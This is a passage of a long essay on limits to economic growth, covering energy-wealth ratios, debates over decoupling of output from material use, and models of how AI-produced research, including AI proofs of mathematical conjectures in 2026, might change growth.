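Timothy Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, makes a much stronger claim in *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2014). He compares the world's energy use with what he calls total wealth, the sum of all the output people have ever produced, adjusted for inflation. The world used about 7.1 watts for every 1,000 dollars of this wealth, at 2005 prices. In 2010, for example, it used 16.9 trillion watts, and total wealth was 2,352 trillion dollars. The ratio varied by only about 3 percent between 1970 and 2010, while annual output more than tripled.

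If the ratio is a law, output cannot grow, or even continue, unless energy use rises. Each year's output adds to the historical total, so energy use must rise by 7.1 watts for every 1,000 dollars that people produce. If energy use stayed the same for a year, output that year would have to be zero, even though people went on farming, building and teaching with 17 trillion watts. This makes sense in Garrett's theory because he counts as production only what makes civilisation larger. But he tests the theory with ordinary figures for world output, which include meals and haircuts.

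Critics objected in 2011 that much past output no longer exists. Garrett answers that consumption has lasting effects. A hamburger feeds someone who goes on to do other things, and the figs and barley that ancient Greeks ate helped in a small way to build modern Greece. That may be true, but it would be surprising if a dollar spent on figs in antiquity required exactly as much energy today as a dollar spent on a power station last year.

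Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2021) reported that the ratio had held for half a century, which covers two thirds of all historical growth in energy use. They concluded that the economy is not really becoming less dependent on resources. Hanley (2025) found that the relationship fails before 1970 but appears probable afterwards. Nolthenius, in *A response to the Hanley submission critique*, confirmed that the ratio has been essentially constant since 1970.

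The constancy is weak evidence for Garrett's theory. A total that covers all of history changes slowly and smoothly, and from 1970 to 2010 it grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Energy use happened to grow at nearly the same rate, so the 41 yearly observations amount to little more than one match between two growth rates. The theory would get a real test if energy use levelled off. Output would then collapse according to Garrett's theory, but by Abbot and Malani's figures it could keep growing by about 1.2 percent a year.

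### A world economy on every atom

Some economists doubt that output per joule could grow at a steady rate for thousands of years, even if no one can calculate a ceiling on it. In *Limits to growth* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson considered an economy that doubles every fifteen years. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes him as saying that it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, and that each atom within a million light years would then have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

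Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan was baffled. In a 2009 Econlib post, he wrote that "Economics is about value, not matter" and asked why everyone couldn't rule over a simulated utopia. Hanson doubted that virtual experiences, however enjoyable, could be worth so much more than life today.

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), repeated the calculation with slower growth. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could have travelled beyond it by then. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

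Some readers made Caplan's objection, and Karnofsky replied in a second post, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He explains that a single experience could in principle be worth 10⁷¹ times the world's annual output. But someone who valued it that highly and cared only about average outcomes would accept almost certain death for one chance in 10⁷¹ of having it. If everyone who has ever lived took that gamble, they would almost certainly all die.

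He then imagines a "perfect year", in which every second is worth as much as the world's current annual output. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would take about 9,000 years to produce as much value as if every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he uses ten times too many seconds in a year.) If that growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still.

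Karnofsky says that this is not a proof. It also depends on his assumption that 2 percent growth means 2 percent more of whatever people really value. Statisticians instead compare each year's output with the previous year's and multiply the results, so they never directly compare how much people value output in the year 10,000 with how much they value it today. Measured output could therefore grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰ without anyone valuing anything 10⁷⁰ times as much.

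The calculation also does not rule out endless growth at a declining percentage rate. An economy that added 2 percent of today's output every year, instead of 2 percent of that year's output, would be 165 times its present size after 8,200 years and still growing.

Value in Karnofsky's sense must have a ceiling if people can only ever reach a finite amount of matter and energy. They could arrange that matter and energy in only a finite number of distinguishable ways, as with the libraries of Deutsch's colonists. For anyone whose tastes don't change, at least one of those arrangements would be no worse than any other. But we have no idea whether the best one is a thousand or 10⁷⁰ times better than life today.

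## 2019 to 2026: whether economies already grow on fewer materials

In 2019 Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, argued in the book *More from Less* that the American economy was already growing while using fewer materials. If he is right, at least one large country has begun to increase its output without a matching increase in the physical resources it uses.

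Economists call the separation of economic growth from resource use decoupling. *Living Within Biophysical Limits* (Boston, 2022) distinguishes relative decoupling, in which resource use grows more slowly than output, from absolute decoupling, in which resource use falls while output grows. If output grows by 2 percent a year and output per tonne of material rises by 1 percent a year, material use still grows 2.7-fold in a century. If output per tonne instead rises by 3 percent a year, material use falls by almost two thirds over the same period.

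### The American figures

McAfee built on work by the environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel, whose interest began in 1987 when a physicist asked him whether buildings were getting lighter. Ausubel and his colleagues later studied American use of 100 commodities from 1900 to 2010. Use of 36 had peaked, and use of another 53 had peaked relative to the size of the economy.

McAfee used data from the United States Geological Survey, which estimates the country's "apparent consumption" of each mineral. For copper, this is domestic production plus imports minus exports. *The Economy Keeps Growing, but Americans Are Using Less Steel, Paper, Fertilizer*, Reason's extract from the book, gives these falls for the whole country, not per person. Most of the figures end in 2015.

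| Resource | Fall from its peak |
|---|---|
| Copper | 40% |
| Timber | about a third |
| Aluminium | 32% |
| Fertiliser | nearly 25% (since 1999) |
| Irrigation water | 22% (1984 to 2014) |
| Paper | nearly 20% |
| Steel | 15% (since 2000) |
| Energy | nearly 2% (2008 to 2017) |

Until about 1970, American metal use had grown almost in step with the economy. Farmers harvested more crops while using less fertiliser and water. Energy use fell slightly over nine years in which the economy grew by more than 15 percent, so energy per unit of output fell by about 15 percent.

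McAfee mentions some exceptions. Americans kept using more plastic, though growth in its use slowed from 5.2 percent a year before 2007 to less than 2 percent between 2009 and 2015. Use of cement, stone, sand and gravel fell sharply after 2007, but he attributes the fall to the recession and thinks use may recover.

He also reports that 66 of the 72 resources the Geological Survey tracks are past their peak. This is good evidence that use of most of these resources has stopped growing, but weaker evidence that it has declined. If use of all 72 had varied at random for 46 years with no trend, we would expect about 70 to be below their record in the final year. The large falls in copper and timber use are better evidence of decline.

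In 2025 Iddo Wernick, a colleague of Ausubel's at Rockefeller University, updated the study of 100 commodities, comparing 2020 with 1970. Use of 41 had fallen, including iron ore and arsenic. Use of 51 had grown more slowly than the economy, and use of 8, including titanium and chicken, had grown faster. Paper and fertiliser are in the group of 51, although McAfee counts them as past their peak. Wernick and McAfee can both be right, because Americans can use less paper than in 1999 and still use more than in 1970.

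Relative decoupling is the usual pattern in the United States, and absolute decoupling is common but not universal. Part of the reduced need for new ore comes from recycling. According to the Center for Sustainable Systems' *U.S. Material Use Factsheet* (2025), recycled metal made up nearly 40 percent of American metal consumption by weight in 2020.

### Why companies save materials, and when total use falls

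According to a summary of his talk on *More From Less* (McAfee, 2019), McAfee holds that competition gives companies a motive to use less material, because materials cost money, and technology gives them the opportunity. For example, a brewer whose customers care about the beer and not the can will pay engineers to make the can thinner, but if it had no competitors it could charge more instead.

He told the interviewer Andy Fitch about a friend who joined an American railway company in 1968. People in the industry believed that only about 5 percent of a company's boxcars were moving on any given day, partly because nobody knew where the rest were. If a company with 1,000 boxcars could raise that share to 10 percent, 500 boxcars would carry the same freight. The company could do without the other 500, which at 30 tons each weigh 15,000 tons. Railways later used computers and sensors to find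 their boxcars.

Saving material doesn't always reduce the total. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would lead people to install more engines. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose the material needed for each unit of some service falls by $k$ percent a year, and each 1 percent saved leads people to buy $\varepsilon$ percent more of the service. If demand would otherwise grow by $g$ percent a year, material use grows by about

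$$g - k + \varepsilon k$$

With $g$ at 1 percent and $k$ at 3 percent, material use falls by 1.4 percent a year if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and grows by 2.5 percent a year if $\varepsilon$ is 1.5. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, greater efficiency never reduces total material use.

Drinks cans are a favourable case for McAfee. The metal is a small part of the price of a beer, so using less of it hardly changes how much people drink. Computer chips are the opposite case, because making them smaller and cheaper led people to put them into almost everything.

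In *A simple extension of dematerialization theory* (2017), Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas compared improvements in technology with growth in demand for 57 materials and products. Total material use had not fallen in any of the 57 cases. Even in information technology, growth in demand had outweighed the material saved. The data covered total demand during a period when many countries were industrialising, so the result is compatible with falling use in the United States. But it is evidence against the idea that better technology alone will reduce the world's use of materials.

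### How McAfee's case met Deutsch's

McAfee gives Simon much of the credit for his own view of resources. He told Fitch that Simon led "a very small tribe" of optimists in the 1970s. Simon expected people to replace a scarce material with another. McAfee adds that computers often let people use less of any material, or none.

McAfee's argument about costs does not depend on Deutsch's argument about physics. A reader's review of *More from Less* lists many of the thinkers the book discusses, including Simon but not Deutsch or Romer. The list is partial, so McAfee may also discuss those two.

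Tupy is the clearest link between the two arguments. He and the economist Gale Pooley cited McAfee's findings in an exchange of essays on Cato Unbound and wrote that dematerialisation "replaces atoms with knowledge". Tupy later wrote the 2023 article with Deutsch about never running out of resources.

The investor Marc Andreessen also drew on both McAfee and Deutsch. In October 2019 he interviewed McAfee about the book for a podcast, which his firm reissued as *More from Less* (Andreessen, McAfee and Chokshi, 2022). According to Miessler's *Extracted Wisdom*, Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* quotes Deutsch on the duty to be optimistic. Rachyl Jones (2023) reported in Fortune that the manifesto also says the world's population could "quite easily" grow to 50 billion or more.

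Deutsch's argument that people can always get more resources is in some tension with McAfee's argument that they will need fewer. The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis noticed this tension in the Cato Unbound exchange, writing that Tupy and Pooley first celebrated ever more abundant metals and then tried to prove that people would extract less. Both arguments could be true if people find ways to use less of a material even when it is cheap, but low prices give companies less reason to look for them.

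### The materials behind imported goods

In *No, the “Environmental Kuznets Curve” won’t save us* (2020), an article on the website Resilience, the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that McAfee's figures omit much of what Americans use because they leave out the resources other countries use to make goods for Americans. If a factory moves from Ohio to China, American use of materials appears to fall even if Americans buy as many of its products as before.

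Suppose people in a country buy 1,000 washing machines a year. Each weighs 50 kilograms, including 40 kilograms of steel, and making it requires 500 kilograms of ore, coal and stone. At first the country makes its own machines from its own raw materials. Then the whole industry moves abroad, and people start buying 1,200 machines a year.

| Measure | Machines made at home | Machines made abroad |
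|---|---|---|
| Apparent consumption of steel | 40 tonnes | 0 |
| Domestic material consumption | 500 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Material footprint | 500 tonnes | 600 tonnes |

Domestic material consumption is the weight of everything extracted in the country, plus imports, minus exports. It counts an imported washing machine as 50 kilograms, while the material footprint counts the 500 kilograms of raw materials used to make it. By the first two measures the country has used far less material, but its footprint has risen by 20 percent.

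Hickel writes that McAfee uses domestic material consumption. For minerals, the Geological Survey's method is narrower still, because it counts imported steel but not the steel in imported machines.

Researchers estimate a material footprint from tables of what industries buy from one another. For example, if each dollar of manufactured goods takes 40 cents' worth of other manufactured goods to make, those goods take another 16 cents' worth, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.67 dollars of production for each dollar's worth that a customer buys. If production takes 3 kilograms of raw material per dollar, the footprint is 5 kilograms per dollar spent.

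For many industries and countries at once, the same sum is

$$F = m\,(I - A)^{-1}\,y$$

where $y$ lists a country's final purchases from each industry in the world, $A$ records what industries buy from each other per dollar of output, $I$ is the identity matrix (the equivalent of the number 1), and $m$ is the weight of raw material each industry extracts per dollar of output.

The method's main weakness is that it allocates materials by spending, using industry averages. If appliance makers use an average of 1 kilogram of raw material per dollar, the method assigns 1,000 kilograms to a 1,000-dollar luxury washing machine and 250 kilograms to a 250-dollar basic one, even if each took 500 kilograms to make.

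### McAfee's answer

McAfee replied to Hickel in Wired. According to the Resilience article, he objected that footprints are estimates and can rise for reasons unrelated to what Americans buy. He wrote that if his neighbours brought him a cake in the year they renovated their house, his footprint would include more timber and copper pipe.

Hickel answered that a bakery is a better comparison. If it installs bigger ovens to make its cakes, some of the ovens' metal belongs in the footprint of a cake. He agreed that footprints are estimates, but said there is no other way to count materials used abroad.

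Hickel is right about the ovens, but McAfee has found a real problem with footprint studies. Many of them count a new factory or road as a purchase by the country that builds it, so China's building boom appears mostly in China's footprint. Others divide the materials among the goods the factory later makes. The two methods can give different trends for the same country.

Hickel has the better argument on the main point. McAfee wants to show that Americans consume more while using fewer materials, so he needs to count the materials used to make everything they consume. Kallis gives the example of a 300-gram smartphone that takes 44.4 kilograms of natural resources to produce. The phone's own weight is less than 1 percent of that total, though it may still save material by replacing other devices.

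McAfee has offered to bet $100,000 at even odds on his forecasts. The Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bets, lists 14 predictions for 2029, including that the United States will use less energy, timber and paper, and less of several metals, than in 2019. Kallis declined to bet, saying the better test was whether the United States could cut its emissions and resource use to a fair share of the world's total by 2040 while still growing. Most of McAfee's bets concern use within the United States, so winning them would not settle the argument about imports.

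### Evidence from many countries

In *The material footprint of nations* (2015), Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues calculated footprints for 186 countries from 1990 to 2008. They found that as countries get richer, they tend to extract a smaller share of the materials they use and import more. In several rich economies, including the United States and Japan, domestic consumption of materials fell or grew much more slowly than output, while the material footprint roughly kept pace with output.

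Across all the countries compared, 10 percent more output went with a footprint about 6 percent larger. By that relationship, a country that doubled its output would increase its footprint by about half. This is relative decoupling, and it doesn't support the idea that rich countries automatically reach absolute decoupling.

Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies of whether economies had grown without matching growth in resource use and emissions. Material use commonly grew more slowly than GDP, which is called relative decoupling. Absolute decoupling, in which resource use or emissions fall while GDP grows, was rare, and most examples concerned carbon emissions in industrial countries. Hickel cites a separate review of 179 studies that found no evidence of absolute decoupling of total resource use in any country.

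The evidence is mixed. The writer Chris Goodall, whose work McAfee used, concluded in 2011 that Britain's use of materials had peaked between 2001 and 2003, and he tried to include imports. Findings depend partly on which years and materials researchers study and how they count trade.

For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook* (2024) estimates that people extracted 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024, an increase of 2.3 percent a year. It projects that extraction in 2060 will be about 60 percent higher than in 2020 if policies don't change. By Abbot and Malani's figures, world output grew by about 3.3 percent a year between 1965 and 2020. Extraction has therefore grown about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than output, which is relative decoupling but not absolute decoupling.

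Absolute decoupling may still be possible. About half of the world's material use by weight is sand, gravel and other building minerals, which countries need in large amounts when they first build cities and roads. McAfee expects India and China to start using less of some resources in the "not-too-distant future". So far, though, his claim that economies can grow on fewer materials holds for particular resources in some rich countries, not for the world economy.

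### What a tonne leaves out

Wernick doubts that the total weight of materials used is a good measure of their effect on nature. A kilogram of cadmium, a poisonous metal, does far more harm than a kilogram of cotton. A country that stopped using 1 tonne of mercury and used 100 more tonnes of gravel would have a larger material footprint but probably a cleaner environment. The Center for Sustainable Systems notes that the American economy has moved from iron and steel towards lighter metals, plastics and composites, which reduces tonnage but not necessarily pollution.

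Hickel replies that across whole economies, total tonnage and environmental damage rise together. His reply and the objection can both be right, since a total over thousands of materials can track damage fairly well even if it is a poor guide to the harm from any one of them. But this means a falling total is not a reliable sign of less harm.

Material use and carbon emissions are also separate measures, because people can cut emissions without using fewer materials. A wind turbine takes steel and concrete to build but burns no fuel. American carbon dioxide emissions fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to Tupy, partly because power companies replaced coal with natural gas. Hickel accepts that several rich countries have cut their emissions while growing, even counting the emissions from making their imports.

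Hickel and Kallis object that emissions are falling too slowly. Kallis cites a study of countries that had achieved some decoupling, whose emissions fell by an average of 2.4 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. He also cites a calculation that rich countries would have to cut emissions by about 11 percent a year to stay within a fair share of what the world can still emit.

The difference matters because carbon dioxide builds up in the air. If emissions fall by a steady fraction $r$ each year, total future emissions are about $1/r$ times the current year's. A country that cuts emissions by 2.4 percent a year would emit about 42 more years' worth at today's rate, compared with about 9 years' worth if it cut them by 11 percent a year.

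The Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, projected that world carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, 1.1 percent more than the year before. It also counted 35 countries that had cut emissions over the previous decade while their economies grew. Carbon is the best example of absolute decoupling in individual countries, but worldwide the decoupling is still only relative.

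### Time prices

Tupy and Pooley instead measure how long people must work to buy things. They divide a good's price by hourly income to get what they call its time price. If something costs 1 dollar and a buyer earns 10 dollars an hour, its time price is 6 minutes. If the price rises to 1.10 dollars and the buyer's pay rises to 12 dollars an hour, the time price falls to 5.5 minutes.

They applied this to the five metals in the Simon-Ehrlich bet. Between September 1980 and September 1990, the price of the basket rose from 1,000 dollars to 1,003.93. World output per hour worked, which they use as a measure of income, rose by about 67 percent. Dividing 1.004 by 1.67 gives 0.60, so the time price fell by about 40 percent. (By their figures, the fall in the real price was 36 percent, not the 58 percent given earlier, because general prices rose by 57.4 percent over the decade.)

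The next table gives their results with average prices for each year instead of the prices on two particular days.

| Period | Measure of income | Fall in time price | Baskets for the work that once bought one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1990 | World output per hour | 54.8% | 2.21 |
| 1980 to 2018 | World output per hour | 57.3% | 2.34 |
| 1900 to 2018 | Pay of American blue-collar workers | 89.2% | 9.26 |
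| 1900 to 2018 | Pay of unskilled American workers | 82.6% | 5.75 |

The long-run gain is large, but nearly all of the increase after 1980 had come by 1990. Between 1990 and 2018, the amount of the five metals that an hour's work could buy rose only about 6 percent, or 0.2 percent a year.

A metal's time price can also fall when its real price doesn't. If the metal's price rises exactly as fast as inflation, its time price still falls whenever real pay rises. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* reports that only copper and nickel cost less in real terms in 2024 than in 1900. The other three metals cost more, but American workers' pay had risen so much that an hour's work bought far more of them. Falling time prices show that wages have risen faster than metal prices, which can happen because workers have become more productive at other work.

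That still matters for the question of limits. If a metal were becoming a limit on growth, its price should rise faster than incomes, and the price of this basket did not do so over the twentieth century.

Tupy and Pooley also multiply the amount each person can afford by the population. World population grew by 71.2 percent between 1980 and 2018, and 2.34 × 1.712 is about 4, so they say the five metals became four times as abundant. They call abundance that grows faster than population "superabundance", which is also the title of their book. But because they multiply by population, their measure of total abundance grows faster than population whenever time prices fall at all.

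They also calculate that each 1 percent increase in population went with a 4.23 percent increase in this total. That doesn't show that the extra people caused the increase, because wages and technology changed over the same years. The figure would look similar even if population growth had slightly slowed the gains. Tupy's *America's Commodity Appetite*, published by HumanProgress, treats Wernick's results as parallel to those in *Superabundance*, but Wernick measured how much of these commodities Americans used, not how easily they could afford them.

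### Damage instead of depletion

Kallis accepts most of what Tupy and Pooley say about metal prices. He agrees that Ehrlich was wrong about shortages and famines, but thinks the bet has little to do with today's problems. "The problem now is not scarcity, but damage," he writes. Coal can stay plentiful and get cheaper even as burning it changes the climate.

Prices can exclude environmental damage. Suppose a mine sells a metal for 10 dollars a kilogram and spends part of that on cleaning its waste water. It then stops cleaning the water and cuts its price to 8 dollars, but people downstream lose fish worth 3 dollars for every kilogram of metal produced. The time price has fallen by 20 percent, while the full cost of the metal has risen from 10 dollars to 11.

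The distinction also explains a disagreement between McAfee and Hickel. Hickel thinks people should extract no more than about 50 billion tonnes of material a year, roughly half of what they extract now. According to Hickel, McAfee called present use "trivial" compared with the weight of Earth's crust. That is a fair point about depletion, since digging up the whole crust at 100 billion tonnes a year would take nearly 300 million years, though only about 680 years if extraction grew by 2.3 percent a year. But the amount of mining a forest or a river can withstand doesn't depend on the weight of the crust.

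Hickel admits that 50 billion tonnes is an estimate and that the right figure must depend on the material, the technology and the place. Tupy and Pooley question whether such limits can be found at all. They cite a 2020 study that combined results from more than 4,600 experiments and surveys and rarely detected a threshold at which an ecosystem suddenly changed. That is a good reason to distrust precise limits, but not to expect little damage, because the study also found that the effects generally grew as the pressure on ecosystems increased.

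Their other reply is that people have solved such problems before. The United States achieved absolute decoupling of one harm from economic output. Its emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that causes acid rain, fell from about 31 million tons in 1970 to 2 million in 2019, while its economy grew several times larger.

Hickel answers that laws cut air pollution, and that growth alone would have increased it. McAfee largely agrees. His book names four causes: technology, capitalism, public awareness and responsive government. The last two matter because, as strategy+business' *Pessimism dematerialized* explains, companies have little reason to avoid harm they don't have to pay for. People had to notice the harm, and governments had to make polluters pay or stop. McAfee also wants a carbon tax and more nuclear power, Brown reports in *Outlining the case for economic growth as sustainability cure,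 not curse*.

So McAfee and his critics disagree less about markets than about whether rich countries should keep growing. Hickel (2025), in *Ecomodernism, Green Growth and the Imperial Arrangement*, turns the argument into one about capitalism itself. Kallis wants rich countries to use less and share more. Tupy and Pooley doubt that voters would accept this, and point to the French protests against higher fuel taxes. Kallis, who interviewed some of the protesters, replies that many objected to an unfair tax and a lack of public transport, not to protecting the climate.

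Carbon dioxide is harder to deal with than sulphur. Much of the harm from sulphur falls near the power stations that release it, so a country that cleans them up gets much of the benefit. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world, so a country that suffers 1 percent of the damage gains only 1 cent from each dollar of harm it prevents and may prefer to let others pay.

This complicates Deutsch's claim that knowledge is the limit on growth. Research has made clean energy cheaper and could make it cheaper still. But governments already know how to tax carbon, and power companies know how to make electricity without burning coal. Where they don't do so, the immediate obstacle is often that polluters don't have to pay for the damage, rather than a shortage of ideas or materials.

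## 2017 to 2026: what binds growth if AI supplies the ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) offers a test of Deutsch's claim. If knowledge is the binding constraint on growth, anything that makes new knowledge much easier to produce should speed up growth until some other input becomes the constraint, as new recipes sped up the bakery's growth until it ran short of flour.

Economists modeled versions of this test before AI could do much research. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, so economists now have some evidence to compare with their models.

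### When machines do the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over people's tasks one after another. They asked what would happen if those tasks included research.

Charles Jones's equation for new ideas gives a short answer if we assume that machines do all the research, twice as much research produces twice as many ideas, and the economy always puts the same share of its output into new machines.

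1. If knowledge rises by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent directly.
2. Part of the extra output goes into machines, which raise output again. If capital earns a third of income, the total rise is 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5 percent.
3. The number of machine researchers therefore also rises by 1.5 percent.
4. Each 1 percent of extra knowledge makes the next percent harder to find, and it takes $1-\phi$ percent more research to keep up the same growth rate. If $1-\phi$ is below 1.5, growth accelerates, and in the model output becomes infinite on a definite date. Economists call this a singularity.

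*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets $1-\phi$ at 3, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for falling research productivity. At that value, automating research alone would not make growth explode, because each 1 percent increase in knowledge would support only half the extra research needed to keep growth steady. Growth would still fade if the population stopped growing.

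If machines also take over the production of everything else, the fixed supply of labour no longer limits output. Then 1 percent more machines make 1 percent more output, which can be used to build 1 percent more machines. Every new idea speeds up this cycle, so growth accelerates no matter how hard ideas are to find.

The published chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion and his co-authors, also gives a reason why this might not happen. It starts from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up a larger share. As machines get better at one thing, further improvements there add less to growth. Growth may therefore depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

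### What unlimited thinking would add

Jones and Tonetti call the hard-to-improve tasks weak links, and they have a formula for how much they matter. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now earn a share $s$ of all income, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the tasks earn 20 percent of income and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the answer is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Unlimited amounts of a fifth of everything people do would raise output by only 25 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for a commuter who spends a fifth of each journey on a bus. If the bus took no time at all, the commuter could make five journeys in the time that four used to take.

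| Share of income the tasks earn now | Output if $\sigma$ = 0.3 | Output if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Output if $\sigma$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

(Output is a multiple of its starting value.)

Software is about 2 percent of American output. Jones and Tonetti use a third of output as a rough figure for all the mental work someone could do at a computer. If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 1 or more, there would be no weak links, and unlimited amounts of any one task would make output infinite.

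They set $\sigma$ at 0.3 because studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and their theory implies that these values are an upper limit for tasks. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. This is further evidence for a low $\sigma$, since we would expect such a fall if computing is plentiful and hard to substitute for other things.

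The 25 percent figure leaves out the other work that people who used to do the free tasks can now do. If they are as good at that work as the people already doing it, output rises by 56 percent.

The larger omission is that new ideas also raise productivity in the other tasks. The formula counts thinking only as a service, like bookkeeping, that helps just where it is performed. But research produces designs and theories, which are non-rival, so a builder, a nurse and a farmer can all use them. If new ideas doubled what people could do in the remaining 80 percent of tasks, output in the example would be 2.5 times its old level, rather than 1.25 times. So the weak-link formula alone isn't enough to work out how much difference abundant knowledge would make.

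### Slow for decades, or infinite by 2060

Jones and Tonetti's full model does include this feedback. They first looked at the past and found that, across the industries they studied, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They calculate that 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950.

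They then ran two versions of the model forwards. In one, machines keep improving at the average rate for American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been at the old growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the work. If machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

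Infinite income is impossible. The model leaves out energy, land and metal, so an infinite result means only that something outside the model would have to stop growth.

The slow version is also less certain than it looks. It depends on how strongly extra output leads, through new ideas and new machines, to still more output. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback on a scale where growth explodes above 1 and settles to a steady rate below it, and they estimate 0.95 for American business. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, that implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, which the economy would take centuries to approach. At 0.8, long-run growth would be 4 percent a year. A modest error in the data could therefore change the long-run result completely, and one of the main inputs, the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, comes from asking ChatGPT, a measurement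 Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

### Deutsch on machines that create knowledge

Deutsch regards the brain as a universal computer, so he thinks a machine could also create new explanations. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that researchers had made no progress towards such a machine because nobody understood how people create explanations. He thought this required an advance in philosophy and that faster computers would not be enough.

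On 24 September 2025 Deutsch discussed this with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you* reports that Altman was speaking at an event in Berlin when his host surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* adds that Altman thought language models might, within a few years, solve quantum gravity, the problem of combining gravity with quantum theory.

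Deutsch does not think we can test for general intelligence the way we test software. He argued that people show their intelligence through their own histories, and that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". Science, in his view, similarly begins when someone sees a problem, and proceeds by guessing and criticising explanations. Altman then asked whether he would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch said he would (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your...*).

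In an interview for Strange Loop, a podcast by the software company Sana, Deutsch distinguished understanding from pattern matching and argued that tools enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. If he is right about present AI, it can make researchers more productive, as a telescope does, but growth still depends on how fast people come up with explanations.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

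A year after that conversation, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) discusses several of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even doing slightly better than a standard approximation method is intractable. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) puts the computer-checkable version of the proof at 17.4 million lines. A few days later OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply large tables of numbers, a question open since the late 1960s (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

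There is a good case for calling this creative. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, said the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Some of the models' results also contradicted expert opinion. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the table-multiplication problem had a different answer, and most people in the field had expected the opposite of another October result. Deutsch thinks knowledge grows by guessing and criticism, and few human guesses are ever tested as strictly as a proof is when a program checks every line.

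But the proofs don't meet the standard Deutsch agreed on with Altman. People had already posed the famous problems, Riemann's in 1859, so the models didn't have to notice a problem that nobody had noticed. Deutsch also asks for explanations. When Aaronson wrote in October, it appeared that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but mathematicians usually also want to know why. The proofs may contain explanations that people can work out over time. If so, this objection would weaken, but the one about choosing problems would remain.

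So by Deutsch's criterion the proofs are not yet evidence of general intelligence. But they do cast doubt on his claim that only evolution and human thought create knowledge. A new algorithm counts as knowledge under his definition because it is information that causes a physical transformation inside a computer. It is hard to credit human thought with a method that no human had thought of or yet understood, except in the sense that people built the machine.

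If people can easily choose problems for AI to work on, it hardly matters for growth whether AI chooses its own. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, counts choosing problems as a possible weak link, since people must still decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, people still set the priorities when AI companies use AI in their own research.

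The usefulness of the new knowledge matters more. One October result, a remarkable theorem, was a way to multiply whole numbers in fewer steps than anyone had thought possible. It won't raise anyone's output, because the saving is tiny. From the formula Aaronson gives, multiplying two numbers of a billion digits each would take about three parts in ten trillion fewer steps, before counting any extra overhead.

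### Ideas that need experiments

A computer can check an idea in mathematics without a physical experiment, but in most research someone has to run one to find out whether an idea works.

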